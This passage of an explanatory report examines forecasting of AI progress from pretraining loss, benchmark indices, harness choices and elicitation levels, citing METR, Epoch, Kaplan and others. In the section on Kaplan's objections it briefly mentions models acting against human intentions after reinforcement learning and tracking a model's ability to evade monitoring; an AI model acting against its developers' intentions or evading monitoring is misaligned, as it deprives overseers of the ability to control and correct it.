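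A sevenfold acceleration in loss doesn't mean that AI became more capable seven times as fast. Techkoll, a Swedish news site, reports that neither Epoch's index nor METR's own shows a matching break. In a research note of 5 December, three METR researchers suggested a possible explanation. A model's benchmark scores depend both on how well its pretrained network predicts text and on how well the model uses extra output tokens, for example in long reasoning. If OpenAI mainly improved the use of extra tokens in 2024 and 2025, and text prediction in 2026, such an index could have risen steadily while the loss barely moved and then fell quickly. METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports.

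There is also a less dramatic explanation for the fall itself. In the LessWrong thread *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model that ended this period, in about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. Anthropic's figures give this some support. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because it had kept falling in the years before.

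A forecast depends heavily on why the loss has fallen faster recently. METR's two lines imply that it fell by less than 0.1 in the years before February 2026 and by roughly 0.1 in the months since. If the recent fall was delayed progress, the whole-period average of about 0.04 a year is a better guide to the future than the latest rate of 0.156.

The loss can also mislead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into tokens. If a new method produces 5% fewer tokens from the same text, an equally good model has a loss about 5% higher per token, because each token carries more information. That would add about 0.05 to a loss of 0.9, which is more than two years of progress at the rate before 2026. OpenAI also measured the loss on only a small amount of its own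 code. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve may be an artefact of the measurement.

### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and says it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he objects to using it as a limit on development. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese press account, summarises his reasons.

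Most importantly, loss doesn't measure the capability that reinforcement learning adds. A falling limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, which was more capable despite its higher loss.

Developers could also easily raise a model's measured loss without making the model weaker, for instance by changing how they train it. In an extreme case, a model that assigns zero probability to the letter Z would have infinite loss on any text containing a Z, yet it could be very capable. A limit based on loss would give developers a reason to look for subtler tricks of this kind. This is less of a problem for forecasting as long as nobody is penalised for a low loss, so the measure is probably more reliable for tracking progress than for restricting it.

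Kaplan also expects that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk that models will act against human intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and says there is evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that developers could also use the time at a limit to find better ways to train. Kaplan would track loss alongside the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

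These objections don't undermine Pachocki's claim that prediction is the foundation of later abilities. But a forecaster also needs to know how fast models improve when the loss stays the same.

### How much models improve at a fixed loss

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated this from 19 reasoning models with published weights. They came out between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranged from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov measured each pretrained model's loss on text from after the models' training data ended, corrected for differences in tokens, and fitted

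index score = a + b × loss + c × release date

The coefficient c is the number of index points that models gain per year at a given loss. Ivanov found a gain of 6.9 points (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so the gain at fixed loss was about 52% of that rate (interval 35% to 75%). It would be about 42% of Epoch's rate for the best models of any kind, which is 16.6 points a year.

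Every 5 index points correspond to a doubling of the time horizon, so a gain of 6.9 points a year means that the tasks an AI agent can complete get about 2.6 times as long each year, even if the pretrained model doesn't improve. A forecast based only on pretraining loss would miss this growth. The estimate also suggests that a limit on loss would at most halve the pace of progress, as Ivanov points out.

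The equation explains 90% of the variation in index scores. The result barely changed when Ivanov measured loss on web text or miscellaneous data instead of code, which makes it less likely that a focus on code distorts comparisons of loss. But c includes everything other than the loss that improved over time. Post-training is probably the largest part, but longer reasoning, training on material that resembles the benchmarks, and better test setups would also raise c.

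The estimate could also be too high because newer models tend to have lower loss, which makes it hard to separate the effect of release date from the effect of loss. If loss on a sample of text is an imperfect measure of how good a pretrained model is, some of the improvement in pretraining will show up as an effect of the date. Ivanov doubts that the figure necessarily applies to the leading companies' models, or to a world with a limit on loss. Under such a limit, companies would put more effort into post-training, and the gain at fixed loss might speed up.

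### Which series to extrapolate

The right series depends on what the forecast is for. Pretraining loss suits forecasts of how good the next pretrained models will be. Benchmark scores in a fixed harness are better for comparing finished models, and the best score in any harness is better for judging what skilled users will be able to do. None of them measures how much useful work AI will do in a company.

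In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons estimated from Epoch's index with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own work. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Real research tasks are messier than benchmark tasks, so some gap is expected.

On an exponential trend, even a 33-fold error may matter less than it seems, because it is only about five doublings. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, as Epoch's figures of 16.6 points a year and 5 points per doubling imply, five doublings take about a year and a half. That delay stays constant only if both series grow at the same rate. Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicted, which would make the delay longer over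 time.

Growth rates are often easier to measure than levels. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for more uncertainty about how long each task takes a human. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could make them too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts the trend up or down but doesn't change the doubling time.

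If the best harness always doubles the time horizon, a forecaster gets the same doubling time with a simple harness as with the best one. In METR's tests, specialised coding products did no better than its own general harnesses, which suggests that the choice of harness has little effect on its time-horizon series. On ARC-AGI-3, the harness effect differs greatly between models, so the choice can change the slope of the trend as well as its level.

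### Fixing the harness or taking the best available

A fixed harness keeps improvements to the harness out of the trend. But if developers train newer models to rely on features that the fixed harness lacks, such as retained reasoning, the trend will understate progress, and the error may grow with each generation.

Using the best available harness for each model avoids this but usually creates the opposite error, because testers spend more effort on the newest models and rarely retest old ones. If last year's model would have scored 10 points more in this year's harness, the trend overstates progress by 10 points.

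The most reliable remedy is to rerun the old models whenever the harness changes. If that is too expensive, or a company has withdrawn a model, the forecaster can run a few models in both harnesses and use the difference in their scores to join the two series. Statisticians do much the same when they replace a product in a price index. If three models each score between 9 and 11 points higher in the new harness, subtracting 10 from the new scores gives a fair continuation of the old series.

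If the same change raises one model's score by 2 points and another's by 30, no single correction works, and the forecaster should report two separate series. ARC-AGI-3 seems to be such a case. Astra gained 80 points from the adapter at low reasoning effort and 36 at maximum effort, so the correction varies even for one model.

### One-off jumps

Switching on a memory feature can raise a score sharply, but a developer can do this only once. A forecaster who treats the jump as a faster rate of progress will expect a similar jump every year.

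Suppose an index stands at 130, 135 and 140 in three successive years, then reaches 155 in the fourth. Tests of the old models show that 10 of the last 15 points came from a new harness. If that 10-point gain doesn't recur, the index should rise by 5 points a year and reach 165 two years later. A straight line fitted to all four scores predicts 168, and repeating the last year's 15-point rise gives 185. If the length of task an agent can complete doubles with every 5 points, it is 16 times as long at 185 as at 165.

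In real data it is hard to tell a jump from a change of pace, because both put the newest scores above the old trend. METR fitted a 1.9-fold increase in pace to Anthropic's index scores, bringing it to about 29 points a year. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump when Anthropic's larger Mythos models arrived, followed by a pace 1.63 times the old one, also matched the data quite well. METR had ruled out a jump with no change of pace, but not this combination.

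If the old pace was about 15 points a year in both versions, one predicts 29 points a year from now on and the other predicts 25. After two years the forecasts would be about 8 points apart, which is roughly a threefold difference in the time horizon. Because the gap grows by about 4 points a year, each additional model would help show which forecast is right.

Removing every jump from a trend would also be a mistake. Step-by-step prompting, tools, reasoning training and better memory each raised scores once, and together they account for a large part of progress since 2022. If similar improvements keep arriving every year or two, a long-run trend that includes them gives a better forecast than one that doesn't. A jump should be removed only if there is reason to think nothing similar will follow, for example because a new harness fixed a fault in the old one.

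### Forecasts at two levels of elicitation

In early 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues made separate predictions for agents with little elicitation and agents with a lot, in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They first compared six forecasting methods by backtesting, which means fitting each method to older models and checking its predictions for newer ones. Some methods predicted a benchmark score directly from a model's release date or training compute. Others first predicted a general measure of ability and then used that to predict the score.

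Pimpale and colleagues used a two-step method for their main forecasts. They predicted a model's Elo rating from its release date, then used that rating to predict its results as an agent. The Elo rating is a score based on how often people prefer the model's replies to another model's. For the start of 2026, they predicted that agents with little elicitation would solve 54% of SWE-bench Verified and that the best agents would solve 87%.

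The best agents came fairly close to the forecast, with Anthropic reporting 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. But the same model solved about 74% in the much simpler mini-SWE-agent, so the forecast for low elicitation was about 20 points too low. Pimpale and colleagues had expected a gap of 33 points between low and high elicitation, and the actual gap was about 7.

The original forecasts came with a warning that they might be too conservative, because the method didn't account for models that use more computation when they answer. Reasoning training probably explains much of the error. It taught models to plan, check their work and recover from mistakes, which older models needed a harness to help them do. The comparison isn't exact, since mini-SWE-agent may be a better simple harness than those used for the original forecasts, and some models may have been trained on the official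 fixes.

The forecast failed mainly because it projected the two levels of elicitation separately, using data from older models, which a good harness helped much more. A forecaster should expect the gap between the two levels to narrow on familiar tasks and perhaps widen again on new ones, as it did for Astra on ARC-AGI-3 less than a year later.
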